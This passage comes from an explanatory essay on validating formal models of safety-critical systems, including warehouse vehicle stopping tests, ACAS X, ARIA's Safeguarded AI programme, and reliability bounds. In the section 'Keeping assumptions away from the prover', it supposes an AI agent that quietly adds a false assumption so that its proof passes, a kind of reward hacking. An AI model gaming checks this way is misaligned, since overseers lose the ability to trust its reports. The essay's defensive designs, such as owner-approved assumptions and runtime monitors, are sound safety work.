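If fewer than 95% of stops were that short, the chance would be even lower. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of stops under these conditions meet the limit. This confidence describes the test method. A vehicle that met the limit in fewer than 95% of stops would pass such a test less than one time in twenty.

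This leaves room for up to one bad stop in 20, which may be far too many if a person is in the way. The team would need 299 stops without a failure to make the same claim about 99% of stops, and the number of tests required soon becomes impractical for very low failure rates.

If one of the 59 stops is too long, the team can't just repeat it. A plan that permits one failure needs 93 stops, and the team has to choose that plan before it starts. Otherwise it could keep testing until it passed by luck. The failed stop is also worth investigating, since it may reveal a condition nobody had considered.

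The team can instead use the same 59 stops to set a number in the model, by taking the lowest braking rate it measured as the lower end of the model's range. A formula from Lützow and colleagues for models with one adjustable width again gives 95% confidence that the range covers at least 95% of future stops. Each extra number that engineers fit to the data increases the number of tests needed, so a model with six adjustable widths, like the one of the car brake, would need 208 tests for the same claim.

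All these calculations assume that the tests are independent samples of the conditions the vehicle will meet. If one driver makes 59 stops on the same patch of concrete in an afternoon, with one vehicle and one set of tyres, the stops share whatever is unusual about that day. The calculation counts them as 59 independent stops, but they may provide only as much evidence as a few. Stops on a dry floor, however many there are, provide no evidence about a wet one. Lützow and colleagues state the same limit for their guarantees, which don't hold when operating conditions change.

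### Choosing the conditions

Domain experts matter more here than statisticians. Only someone who knows the warehouse can say that staff wash the floor every evening, that pallets leave dust in one aisle, or that the ramp by the loading door freezes in January. A mechanic can add that tyres harden with age and that a heavy load shifts the vehicle's weight.

A random sample of stops from normal use can miss the most dangerous condition. Suppose the floor is wet for 2% of stops, and the vehicle fails all of those and no others. It succeeds in 98% of stops, so the 95% claim is true. The chance that 59 random stops include no wet floor, and the vehicle therefore passes the test, is 0.98⁵⁹, or about 30%.

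The remedy is to treat each important condition as a separate claim, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Lützow and colleagues counted 96 for the car brake, even with temperatures and surfaces divided only roughly. For the vehicle, three floor conditions, two loads and two states of tyre wear make 12 combinations, and 59 stops for each would mean 708 tests.

Experts can reduce this by naming the worst case. The team could do the following:

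1. **Ask each expert separately what lengthens a stop.** The cleaner, the mechanic and the shift supervisor will probably give different lists. If all three name the wet floor, it clearly belongs in the tests, but the condition that only one of them mentions may be the more valuable find.
2. **Make a few stops in every combination.** These aren't enough for a statistical claim, but they show whether the experts have ranked the conditions correctly. If worn tyres turn out to grip better on a dusty floor, somebody's understanding is wrong and the team should find out why before going on.
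3. **Make all 59 stops in the worst combination,** spread over several days and vehicles.
4. **Write the rest down as restrictions.** If nobody has tested the vehicle on ice, the model should contain the assumption that it never drives on ice, and somebody has to keep it off the ramp in January.

If the worst combination passes, the experts' ranking and a few trial stops are reasonable grounds for thinking the others are safe, but the 95% confidence applies only to the combination the team fully tested. The assumption register should list the two kinds of evidence separately.

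The vehicle would fail immediately on the wet floor, and the team would have to lower the speed limit or keep the vehicles parked until the floor dried.

### ACAS X and its table of advice

ACAS X, the successor to the aircraft collision avoidance system TCAS II, is an example of how a proof, a working system and measurements of people can be used together. It chooses its advice to pilots from a table too large for anyone to judge by reading. Engineers calculated the table with a program that weighs the risk of a collision against unnecessary alarms, using a model of how aircraft and pilots behave.

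Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues (2015), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked out when a given piece of advice is safe. They wanted to keep the aircraft from coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Their assumptions about motion are simple enough for a pilot to dispute:

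- The other aircraft flies in a straight line at a constant speed.
- The aircraft that receives the advice keeps its horizontal course and speed.
- Its pilot follows the advice by changing the vertical speed at a certain minimum rate until the aircraft climbs or descends as fast as advised.

They used these assumptions to derive formulas for the safe regions, which are the combinations of distance, height and speed for which following the advice prevents a near collision. They proved the formulas correct with KeYmaera, a proof assistant for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden decisions. They also derived safe regions for pilots who respond after a delay.

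A simple case shows how such a region depends on the pilot. Two aircraft approach each other at the same height, closing at 800 feet per second, and one is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. If its pilot immediately pulls up at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, the aircraft reaches that rate after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet. It needs another 2.4 seconds to gain the remaining 61 of the required 100 feet, so the advice is safe if the aircraft are at least about 5,000 feet apart when it arrives. If the pilot takes five seconds to react, they must be about 9,000 feet apart, and the same advice at 6,000 feet would be unsafe.

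Jeannin and colleagues then compared their regions with the advice in the then-current version of ACAS X and found cases where the two conflicted. A conflict doesn't prove that the table is wrong. ACAS X can change its advice a moment later, and a later correction could still prevent the near collision. In further work the same year, the researchers extended their proofs to sequences of advice and called advice that could be corrected in this way "safeable". In other cases it may already be too late for any advice to work. The designers of ACAS X have to decide which explanation applies, just as Arm's architects had to decide whether a strange result was a bug.

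The comparison tests the table against assumptions about pilots but can't test those assumptions. To test them, engineers need recordings from simulators and real flights, including some where crews respond late or do the opposite of what the system advises, as one crew did at Überlingen. As with a measured stop, they can check whether the aircraft's path in each recording stays within what the model allows. If one crew takes eight seconds to react instead of five, the model is false for that crew, and the safe distance in the example grows from about 9,000 feet to about 11,300.

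## Reviewing models that AI systems help to write

Specialists wrote line by line most of the models and proofs described so far, and could explain why each line was there. AI systems now produce such work much faster than anyone can read it. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) reports that he and his collaborators translated two sets of theorems about fluid flow into Lean in about 48 hours each. One translation has 414,000 lines and the other 208,000. The first proof that seL4's code was correct was about as long as the shorter translation and took 11 person-years. Reading the longer translation at two seconds a line would take 230 hours.

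Nobody has to read most of those lines, because Lean has checked them. People still have to read the theorem, the definitions it uses and anything it assumes, and the person running the AI system may not know the subject well enough to do it. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Dmitriy Traytel (2026), who works on tools for the proof assistant Isabelle, describes asking Anthropic's Claude to formalise a financial mathematics paper that his second cousin had co-written. Three weeks later he had a finished proof of more than 100,000 lines, although he calls himself "quite clueless" about financial mathematics. Isabelle can guarantee that the theorem follows from the definitions, but someone like his cousin has to check that the definitions match the concepts used in finance.

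In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven mathematicians who use Lean warn against rushing (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They support a large, coordinated effort but think a badly done one would probably cause lasting damage.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding agency, has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", which Dalrymple (2024) proposed in *Safeguarded AI*. AI systems would help experts write a world model of something like an electricity grid, together with a specification of what counts as safe. Another AI system would search for a proof that a controller meets the specification, and a small trusted program would check the proof before anyone switched the controller on. The proof would apply to the real system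 only if the world model was accurate, so Dalrymple wanted teams of people to audit the model and review every change to it.

One of his example specifications shows what such an audit could catch. Write H(v, c) for "person v comes to harm when the AI controller is in charge" and H(v, 0) for "person v comes to harm when the controller does nothing". The specification is

P(there is a v with H(v, c) and not H(v, 0)) < 10⁻⁴.

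The formula requires the controller to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been safe if it had done nothing. Suppose that a grid left alone would black out a whole city. The formula then ignores everyone the blackout harms, because they would have been harmed anyway, and a controller that also lets the city go dark would satisfy it. A grid engineer would probably object at once, because doing nothing is not a safe alternative in that job, but a proof assistant would not flag the problem.

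In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop specialised AI systems and moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools. In a November interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Nora Ammann later succeeded him as director. Her thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), treats an early international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before and aims instead to let "fleets of AI agents" produce verified software, hardware and models.

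Ammann writes that, as AI systems do more of the proving, the "trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The trust base is whatever people have to accept without proof. She asks for tools that help people with several jobs, which would look like this for the warehouse vehicle:

- **Authoring.** A supervisor describes the aisles in ordinary words or draws them, and an AI system turns this into a model that both can edit.
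- **Elicitation.** The tool helps the supervisor state things that nobody has written down, such as who has the right of way at the loading door.
- **Auditing.** The tool looks for edge cases and hidden assumptions, and shows the supervisor a case where someone steps backwards into the aisle.
- **Oversight.** When AI agents make hundreds of changes in a night, the tool picks out the few that need a human decision and shows where each came from.

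The new plan also moved the programme away from physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the agency dropped a planned second round of funding for applications such as energy grids and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. In software security, engineers can often specify every input an attacker could send, whereas they can't specify everything that could happen in a warehouse full of people. The programme may therefore produce more proofs, but it will provide less evidence about whether experts can audit a model of a physical system.

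ARIA doesn't expect the proofs to be enough even there. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), warns that a specification may be incomplete and that assumptions can fail once a system is in use. In each eight-week cycle, a team builds and verifies something for six weeks. An independent red team, which can watch the whole process, then attacks it for a week, and the builders spend the last week learning from the result. The call also says that the knowledge of people who run critical infrastructure is essential to getting specifications right.

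### What the programme has funded and delivered

ARIA lists 22 projects on the mathematical theory of modelling languages, 15 of them still active. The blog post *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* says that all but a few of the theory teams have left the main project and may now pursue their own ideas. ARIA also pays six teams to work on law, governance and ways for the public to decide which risks are acceptable. In 2025 it offered another £14.2 million for the software that stores the models and the interfaces through which people use them. The software lab Ink & Switch joined with a project it describes in *Introducing GAIOS*.

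The start-up HASH works on both interfaces and an application. For its SAILS project (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management), HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains. It used the interviews to build a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes and to pick the most promising uses for AI.

In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), a June interview, chief executive Dei Vilkinsons and chief technology officer Ciaran Morinan say that a supply chain that looks like ten steps on a chart may have 50 steps and 20 branches, plus rules for whom to call when something goes wrong. Company records often leave out the decisions that determine how the system works, because experts carry them in their heads. An AI system that builds a model from the records alone would therefore miss those decisions. Morinan adds that people can talk for some time before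 noticing that they mean completely different things by "model" or "specification".

The interviews are good evidence that experts know things the records don't contain. They don't show whether the resulting models are right, and neither ARIA nor HASH has reported how many mistakes the experts found in them. Vilkinsons described real-world applications as work still to come in the next year.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) call measures the interfaces' success by reviews from other teams in the programme, who rate how relevant and useful the features are. People in the reading experiments preferred English to formulas but were no more accurate at judging it, so an interface could earn excellent reviews without helping anyone find an error. A better test would be to plant errors in a model and count how many of them users find.

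### CatColab and the flight records

CatColab is a shared online notebook for building formal models, many of them as diagrams. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) describes a release that focuses on joining small models into larger ones. In one example, the same predator–prey pattern appears twice, once for rabbits eating grass and once for foxes eating rabbits. A separate diagram shows that the predator in the first copy is the prey in the second. An ecologist can check the small pattern once and then look at how the copies connect, where they might ask whether the foxes eat anything else. The notebook also keeps a dated history, so a reviewer can see what has changed since the last review.

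*Changing the frame*, a September 2026 Ink & Switch essay by Evan Patterson, shows how an AI system might contribute to a formal model. Patterson worries that reviewing a model is passive and often boring, whereas people who build one have to confront its problems. He would rather people and AI systems build the model together in small steps, adding one constraint at a time and letting a separate program check each one.

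He demonstrates this on public records of American air travel. The data have three tables. A ticket covers a whole journey, a "market" covers one direction of it, and a coupon covers a single flight. Each coupon points to a market and to a ticket, and each market points to a ticket. The first proposed constraint is that both routes lead to the same place:

ticket(market(coupon)) = ticket(coupon).

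The program checks this against every coupon. If it holds, the direct link from coupon to ticket is redundant and the modeller can delete it. Patterson found that AI systems were good at suggesting further constraints, such as "every market has at least one coupon". Many, but not all, of the suggestions held for the data.

This division of work is sensible because the AI system can guess freely and a wrong guess does little harm. But a constraint may hold for the data and still be false of air travel. For example, the agency publishes the records quarterly, so "every ticket is from the same quarter" will pass on one file and fail when the next arrives. That error is easy to spot, but spotting other false constraints takes someone who knows how airlines sell tickets.

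### Choosing between formulas by example

An AI system can also turn one English sentence into several formulas and let the expert choose between them without reading any. Prasad and colleagues found that people often choose better this way. Suppose the sentence is "the red light is on in exactly one state". A trace here is an endless sequence of states in which the light is either on or off. Write r for "the red light is on", and let F mean "at some point", G "from now on", X "in the next state" and U "until". The AI system proposes four candidates:

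| | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | F r | The light is on at least once |
| B | F (r ∧ X G ¬r) | The light is on at least once, and there is a last time |
| C | ¬r U (r ∧ X G ¬r) | The light is on exactly once |
| D | G (r → X G ¬r) | The light is on at most once |

The tool takes two candidates, φ and ψ, and asks a solver for a trace that satisfies one but not the other, so that either φ ∧ ¬ψ or ψ ∧ ¬φ is true of it. If no such trace exists, the formulas mean the same and the tool can drop one of them. Otherwise it can show the trace to the expert. These are some traces it might consider:

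| Trace | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Off, on, off, on, then off for ever | allows | allows | forbids | forbids |
| 2. Always off | forbids | forbids | forbids | allows |
| 3. Always on | allows | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| 4. Off, on, then off for ever | allows | allows | allows | allows |

Trace 1 is the best first question because it divides the candidates evenly. The expert rejects it because the light is on twice, so the tool eliminates A and B. Of the remaining two, only D allows trace 2. The expert rejects that trace too, which leaves C, the right answer, after two questions. Eight candidates would take three questions if every trace divided them evenly. They may take more in practice, and one careless answer can eliminate the right formula. A tool can guard against this by requiring two answers against a candidate before dropping it.

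The method is weakest when all the candidates share an error. Suppose the AI system had proposed only A and B. They disagree about trace 3, so the tool shows the expert that trace, in which the light is always on. The expert correctly rejects the trace, and the tool returns B, which allows the light to flash twice or two hundred times. The expert never saw a flashing light, because A and B both allow it and the tool shows only traces on which the candidates disagree.

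The tool can reduce this risk by making small changes to the surviving formula and treating the results as new candidates. F is shorthand for "true U", so B can be written as true U (r ∧ X G ¬r). Replacing "true" with "¬r" gives C, and the tool can then ask about a trace that satisfies B but not C.

A misunderstanding of the sentence itself is harder to catch. A traffic engineer might use "state" for a stage in a signal's cycle, such as stop, get ready or go. She would then read the sentence to mean that red belongs to only one of these stages and comes back in every cycle. She would reject traces 1 and 2 because in both the light eventually stays off forever. Her answers would all be right, but the tool would again return C, which is wrong for her signal because it forbids the signal from ever showing red a second time.

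All four candidates allow Trace 4, so it can't distinguish between them, but her rejecting it would have exposed the mistake. A review should therefore end with a few traces that the surviving formula allows and a few that it forbids, whether or not the candidates disagreed about them. If she rejects a trace that every candidate allows, the team needs a new formula.

Even this can't expose anything missing from the traces. If r really stands for "the controller has told the red light to switch on", no trace can show a burnt-out bulb, so an electrician would have to ask about that.

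### What AI agents proved about lean-zip

The lean-zip project shows where faults can remain when AI agents write the proofs. In 2026, the agents wrote a compression program in Lean and proved that decompressing its output gives back the original data.

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs. About 105 million fuzzing runs on lean-zip revealed two faults, both in code that the proof didn't cover. Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, could write past the end of a block of memory. The other fault was in lean-zip's code for reading archive files, which had no proof. If a damaged file listed an enormous size for its contents, the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory.

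The proved code held up well, and the bugs were in the connecting code, tools and specifications. Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern in the systems they tested almost ten years earlier. AI agents made the proof easier to produce, but the bugs still occurred in the same places. An auditor of AI-written software should still start by finding out which files the theorem covers.

The theorem is also weaker than it may sound, because a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it. Anyone who exchanges files would also want to know whether the program can open archives made by other software and whether its compressed files are any smaller.

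### How faithful AI-written models are

AI systems' scores for writing proofs and programs can mislead readers about how well they write formal models. ARIA's 2026 call cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. Off-the-shelf AI models wrote programs that provably satisfied 82% of the specifications in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verification tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Today's AI models are much stronger. But even a score of 100% wouldn't show that an AI system can write a faithful specification, because the benchmark supplied the specifications.

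SysMoBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests the modelling itself. An AI system receives the source code of a real program, such as a lock in an operating system or a database's version of the Raft agreement method, and has to write a TLA+ model of it. The benchmark then checks four things:

1. whether the model is valid TLA+;
2. whether the model checker can run it;
3. whether it agrees with traces recorded from the real program;
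4. whether it has the properties that the system should have.

The AI systems of 2025 did well on small programs such as locks and much worse on large ones. Those results are too old to show how well current AI systems would do, but a team could still apply the four checks to its own AI-written model. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?* (2026), which introduces an article by the Specula research team, calls modelling system code the basic ability that AI agents need for model checking.

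The third check matters most for faithfulness. An AI system that has seen many descriptions of Raft can write a good model of the published algorithm without closely examining the program it was given. That model would pass the first two checks and probably the fourth. Microsoft's CCF, for example, uses a modified Raft, and several of its bugs were in places where the program differed from what its designers intended. With a textbook model, those differences would have gone unnoticed until someone compared the model with a trace.

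Often there is no running program to compare a specification with. In *Intent Formalization* (2026), Shuvendu Lahiri argues that checking specifications is now the main bottleneck, because only the user can say whether one is right. Researchers must therefore rely on substitutes, such as tests and short questions to the user. Lahiri wants the amount of formality to depend on the stakes, from a few tests that rule out likely misunderstandings to a complete specification with a proof.

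### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems can also look for errors in a model, for example by comparing a long specification with a thousand pages of manuals in an afternoon. Anthropic's reports about seL4 and the comparison of AWS's DNS code with its model show that AI can find real problems in software that experts had already studied.

In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) explains that he gives a promising argument to two or three other AI models, asks them what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as settling anything. This is a good rule because an objection usually points to something a person can check, such as a missing case, while agreement does not. The models may agree only because the one that wrote the argument and the one that reviewed it learned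 the same mistake from similar training data. The AI judges that approved the contradictory theorem about Fresnel integrals made this kind of shared mistake.

A hypothetical example shows why repeating the review helps less and less. Suppose an AI-written model contains 100 errors, 30 of which come from misunderstandings that the reviewing system shares. In each pass, the reviewer finds 80% of the remaining ordinary errors but only 10% of the remaining shared ones.

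| | Ordinary errors left | Shared errors left | Share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| After one pass | 14 | 27 | 66% |
| After two passes | 3 | 24 | 89% |

Two passes remove almost three quarters of the errors, but nearly all the remaining ones are of the kind that AI reviewers miss, so a third pass would achieve little. The team is more likely to find them by asking someone who has worked in the warehouse or by taking measurements. It should therefore run the AI reviews first and save the experts' time for what is left. It should also give the experts the model without the AI system's verdict, which might persuade them that there is nothing to find.

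### Keeping assumptions away from the prover

An AI agent that writes proofs can have a reason to change the model. Suppose the warehouse team lowers the assumed braking rate to 1.25 m/s², as measured on the wet floor, and tells an agent to repair the stopping proof. No valid proof exists for travel at full speed. The agent could report this, or it could add the line "the floor is dry" to W and produce a proof that the proof assistant would accept.

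Dalrymple said in the 2025 interview that a trusted proof checker is much harder for AI systems to "reward hack", meaning to earn a good score without doing what people wanted. He is right about the proof, but the checker cannot test whether the team meant to allow the assumptions behind it. Ammann's thesis leaves open how much people can gain from AI agents in this work, because that depends on how reliable and well aligned the agents are.

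The simplest protection is to store the requirement, the specification and the assumptions separately from the proofs and let the agent change only the proofs. If the agent needs another assumption, it has to send a request to the person listed as the owner in the assumption register, with the reason and a trace that shows what goes wrong without the assumption. The definitions need the same protection, because an agent that can redefine "obstacle" can change what the theorem means without editing it.

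In the warehouse, the manager would receive one sentence, "the floor is always dry", and a trace of a vehicle sliding into a pallet. He could tell that the sentence is false without reading the proof, because he knows the cleaners wet the floor every evening.

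## Deciding how far to rely on a model, and when to stop

A manager eventually has to decide whether the warehouse vehicle may run. The team can provide a proof, an assumption register, minutes of the expert review and stopping tests, but the manager still has to judge whether these are enough. That also depends on how the vehicle will be used, because a model without pedestrians may be good enough for a fenced aisle but dangerous to rely on in the packing area. The team should therefore first write down the use it wants approved, such as "in fenced aisles 1 to 3, on dry or wet floors, at up to 1.7 m/s".

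### An assurance case for the vehicle

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is fit for a stated use. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the main parts, which could look like this for the vehicle:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the fenced aisles, at up to 1.7 m/s, the vehicle never hits a stationary obstacle |
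| Argument | The vehicle covers 0.34 m before it brakes and at most 1.16 m afterwards, and its sensor reports obstacles 1.5 m ahead |
| Evidence | The proof, logs of the controller's reaction time, and 59 stops on a wet floor that each took 1.16 m or less |
| Side claim | A wet floor with worn tyres is the worst condition in these aisles |
| Defeater | Forklifts leak hydraulic oil, which is more slippery than water |

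A defeater is a doubt about a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. The table leaves out another defeater in the case. "Never" requires every stop to be short enough, but 59 good stops show, with 95% confidence, only that at least 19 in 20 are. Someone who read just the proof or just the test report could easily miss this. The team can weaken the claim, test more, or lower the speed until even the longest stop leaves a wide margin.

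Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, made the search for defeaters central to their method because people tend to look for evidence that they are right. They want the finished case to record each doubt and the response to it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests answering some objections with a claim that denies them. Here the claim would be "no oil reaches aisles 1 to 3", and it would need its own evidence, such as inspection records. The team could also test the vehicle on an oily floor. If it does neither, the manager has to accept the doubt or refuse to run the vehicle.

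The team can judge how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim by asking how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Stopping well on a dry floor is about equally likely whether or not the brakes are adequate on a wet floor, so it can't support a claim about wet floors.

Practitioners have no agreed point at which the evidence becomes enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Bloomfield and Rushby's method to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. Some of the evidence was about whether a process could detect a problem, but it remained doubtful whether the process would do so in time. Under the method, practitioners choose their own threshold and set such a doubt aside while weighing the other evidence. Setting it aside could be a serious mistake if late detection is worthless, so somebody has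 to consider separately what happens if the doubt is justified.

### NASA's scales and the aviation rules

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which grew out of the agency's response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, offers a more uniform way to describe the evidence. Assessors rate eleven factors from 0 to 4. Five concern how developers built and checked the model, including its validation. The other six concern a particular use of it, including the quality of the inputs and how sensitive the results are to small changes. These are the levels for validation, slightly simplified:

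| Level | What the model's results agree with |
|---|---|
| 4 | Measurements of the real system in its real environment, over its whole range of operation |
| 3 | Measurements of the real system in a representative environment, over much of that range |
| 2 | Measurements of a representative system, at some points within the range |
| 1 | No measurements yet, but the concept suits the problem |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence |

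The vehicle's original model, with a braking rate of 2 m/s², agrees with stops on a dry floor but not on a wet one. A strict assessor would not give it a score above 2. If the team declared the model only for dry floors, the same tests could earn it a 3 or even a 4, because they would cover more of that smaller range. This is legitimate as long as someone keeps the vehicle off wet floors. NASA requires developers to record a model's permissible uses. Anyone who goes beyond them must attach a warning that states which limit was exceeded, by how much, and the likely consequences.

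NASA advises against combining the ratings. An average would let excellent paperwork make up for missing measurements. NASA also sets no minimum levels, so each project chooses its own. A project should require higher ratings when the model strongly influences the decision. That influence ranges from small, when engineers have ample test data from the real system, to decisive, when they have no other information.

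In ARP4754B, civil aviation's guidelines for developing aircraft and their systems, validation means checking that the requirements are correct and complete, and verification means checking that the finished system meets them. DO-333, a supplement to the software standard DO-178C, lets engineers replace some tests and reviews with proofs. The engineers must show that the proof method is sound, and describe and justify every assumption.

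The Warsaw accident shows why it is useful to separate verification from validation. Software that unlocked the spoilers exactly as specified would have passed verification, and only validation could have tested whether the rule for detecting a landing was right.

For a small team, an assurance case is probably the most useful of these tools, because writing one requires explaining why the evidence supports the claim. NASA's levels are a quick way to find the weakest evidence in the case.

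### How rare a failure testing can rule out

Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 good stops, for example, the bound is 0.1%. The same rule works for hours of operation if the failure rate is constant.

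A common target for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. Engineers testing ten copies at once would wait 114,155 years on average to see the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

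Faster testing helps if a system rarely receives input. Butler and Finelli calculated that, at a tenth of a second per test, engineers would need about 1.3 years to test a system that receives one input a day. But flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that rate would be no faster than running them in real time.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that such a strict target is reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

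Regulators have dealt with this in different ways. Littlewood and Strigini report that the committee behind aviation's software rules considered numerical targets but rejected them because no available method gave results it could trust. The committee relied instead on good engineering practice, which Littlewood and Strigini thought provided far less assurance than the target implies. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that it can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, designers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower failure rate also needed other protection.

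The company can set a much less demanding target for the warehouse. If it accepts one collision per 100,000 hours, it needs 300,000 hours without a collision, which 60 vehicles could complete in a year if each ran for 5,000 hours. It could keep people out of the aisles during that time, but the result would then apply only to aisles without people.

### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much this helps. Someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure should give the system a probability of

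t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 good hours, there is an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000.

An engineer with strong earlier evidence can expect a much longer time to failure, but most of the confidence then comes from that evidence. In the simplest version of the formula, the median time to failure after a successful test is the median the engineer expected before the test plus the length of the test. An engineer who expects a million hours after a 1,000-hour test must already have expected 999,000 hours before it.

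A good track record is rarely strong enough evidence. If a development method has succeeded in all n previous projects and nobody has other information about it, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten projects. Even this holds only if the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that similarity.

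Proofs can contribute more, within limits. Let A mean that the proof is valid, the machine satisfies S and every assumption in W is true. Let F be a collision with a stationary obstacle. Then

P(F) ≤ P(F given A) + P(not A).

The bound is conservative because it counts every case where an assumption is false as a collision. The proof makes the first term zero, which leaves only the probability that A is false.

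Suppose that validation has made the team 90% sure of A. There is then a 90% chance that the vehicle never hits a stationary obstacle, and a 10% chance that it does so at some unknown rate. The last column of this table assumes the worst possible rate:

| Further hours, compared with the good hours so far | Chance of a collision, with no earlier evidence | Chance of a collision, if 90% sure of A |
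|---|---|---|
| The same number | 50% | 2.6% at most |
| Ten times as many | 91% | 7.3% at most |
| Any number | Approaches 100% | 10% at most |

So proof, validation and testing together can justify far more operation than testing alone, but they still fall short of the airliner target. With no earlier evidence, it takes a billion hours without failure to bring the chance of a failure in the next hour down to one in a billion. Being 90% sure of A reduces this to about 39 million hours, or roughly 4,500 years. If the team's 90% is only a guess, the figures in the last column are guesses too.

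### Checking the model while the machine runs

A team can also keep testing the model during operation with a runtime monitor, a program that checks whether observations still agree with the model. With ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, engineers derive the monitor from the model and prove that the monitor is correct.

Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes the method as a way to transfer a safety proof from a model to a real machine. The proof has the form

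start → [model] safe,

which means that from any state satisfying the starting condition, every state the model can reach is safe. The monitor compares two successive measurements of the real machine and checks whether the model could have gone from one to the other. If it could, the proof also covers the new state. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, explains that engineers do most of this proof in advance. What remains is a formula, and the monitor only has to fill in the measured values.

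The original model of the warehouse vehicle assumes that braking reduces its speed by at least 2 m/s every second. Let v be one speed reading and v⁺ the reading 0.1 seconds later. Until the vehicle stops, the monitor checks that

v⁺ ≤ v − 0.2.

On the wet floor, the vehicle slows only from 2.00 to 1.875 m/s. The model allows at most 1.80 m/s, so the check fails and the vehicle switches to a fallback. For example, it could finish the stop and then lower its speed limit from 2 to about 1.7 m/s, the safe speed at the wet floor's braking rate of 1.25 m/s².

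The monitor can even detect some things that the model leaves out, such as a moving pedestrian. The model assumes that obstacles are fixed, so when the vehicle drives toward one at 2 m/s, the distance should shrink by 0.2 m in 0.1 seconds. If a pedestrian is walking toward the vehicle at 1 m/s, the distance shrinks by 0.3 m instead, and the check fails.

ModelPlex can also check commands before they take effect. If an AI planner issues a command to speed up when there is no longer room to stop, the monitor rejects it and brakes. The planner itself needs no proof, so this approach suits controllers that nobody knows how to verify.

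Monitors work less well when sensors are imprecise. Suppose each speed reading can be wrong by 0.05 m/s in either direction. A real drop of 0.2 m/s can then be measured as 0.1 m/s, so the monitor has to accept a measured drop of 0.1 m/s to avoid false alarms. It would then usually accept the wet floor's drop of 0.125 m/s too. The monitor is guaranteed to detect the wet floor only after 0.3 seconds of braking. By then the vehicle is 0.56 m from the obstacle and needs another 1.06 m to stop.

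The alarm is too late to prevent that collision, but it can help prevent the next one. The guarantee in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) has the same limitation. The monitor detects a departure from the model as soon as its physical effects are observable, but recovery depends on the fallback starting when the departure begins. The vehicle should therefore test its brakes where nothing is in the way, for example whenever it leaves the charger, although this test won't detect a wet patch in aisle 3.

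A monitor can't check something that nobody measures, such as a person behind a shelf. An alarm is useful only if the fallback works. Schiaparelli's software detected that its instruments disagreed, but its planned response led to the crash. AWS's engineers had no prepared procedure for the overload that followed the DynamoDB outage.

Stopping is usually a good fallback for a warehouse vehicle, but an aircraft can't stop in the air. The team has to test the fallback under the conditions that would trigger it, including low battery and a failed sensor. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car's backup system should satisfy a smaller specification and rely on weaker assumptions than the main system. Ammann includes monitoring in ARIA's programme as an additional layer of defence.

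### Are some systems too complex to validate?

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs can't provide strong guarantees about AI systems in the physical world. He writes that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology, where scientists still can't explain much of the RNA in the human body.

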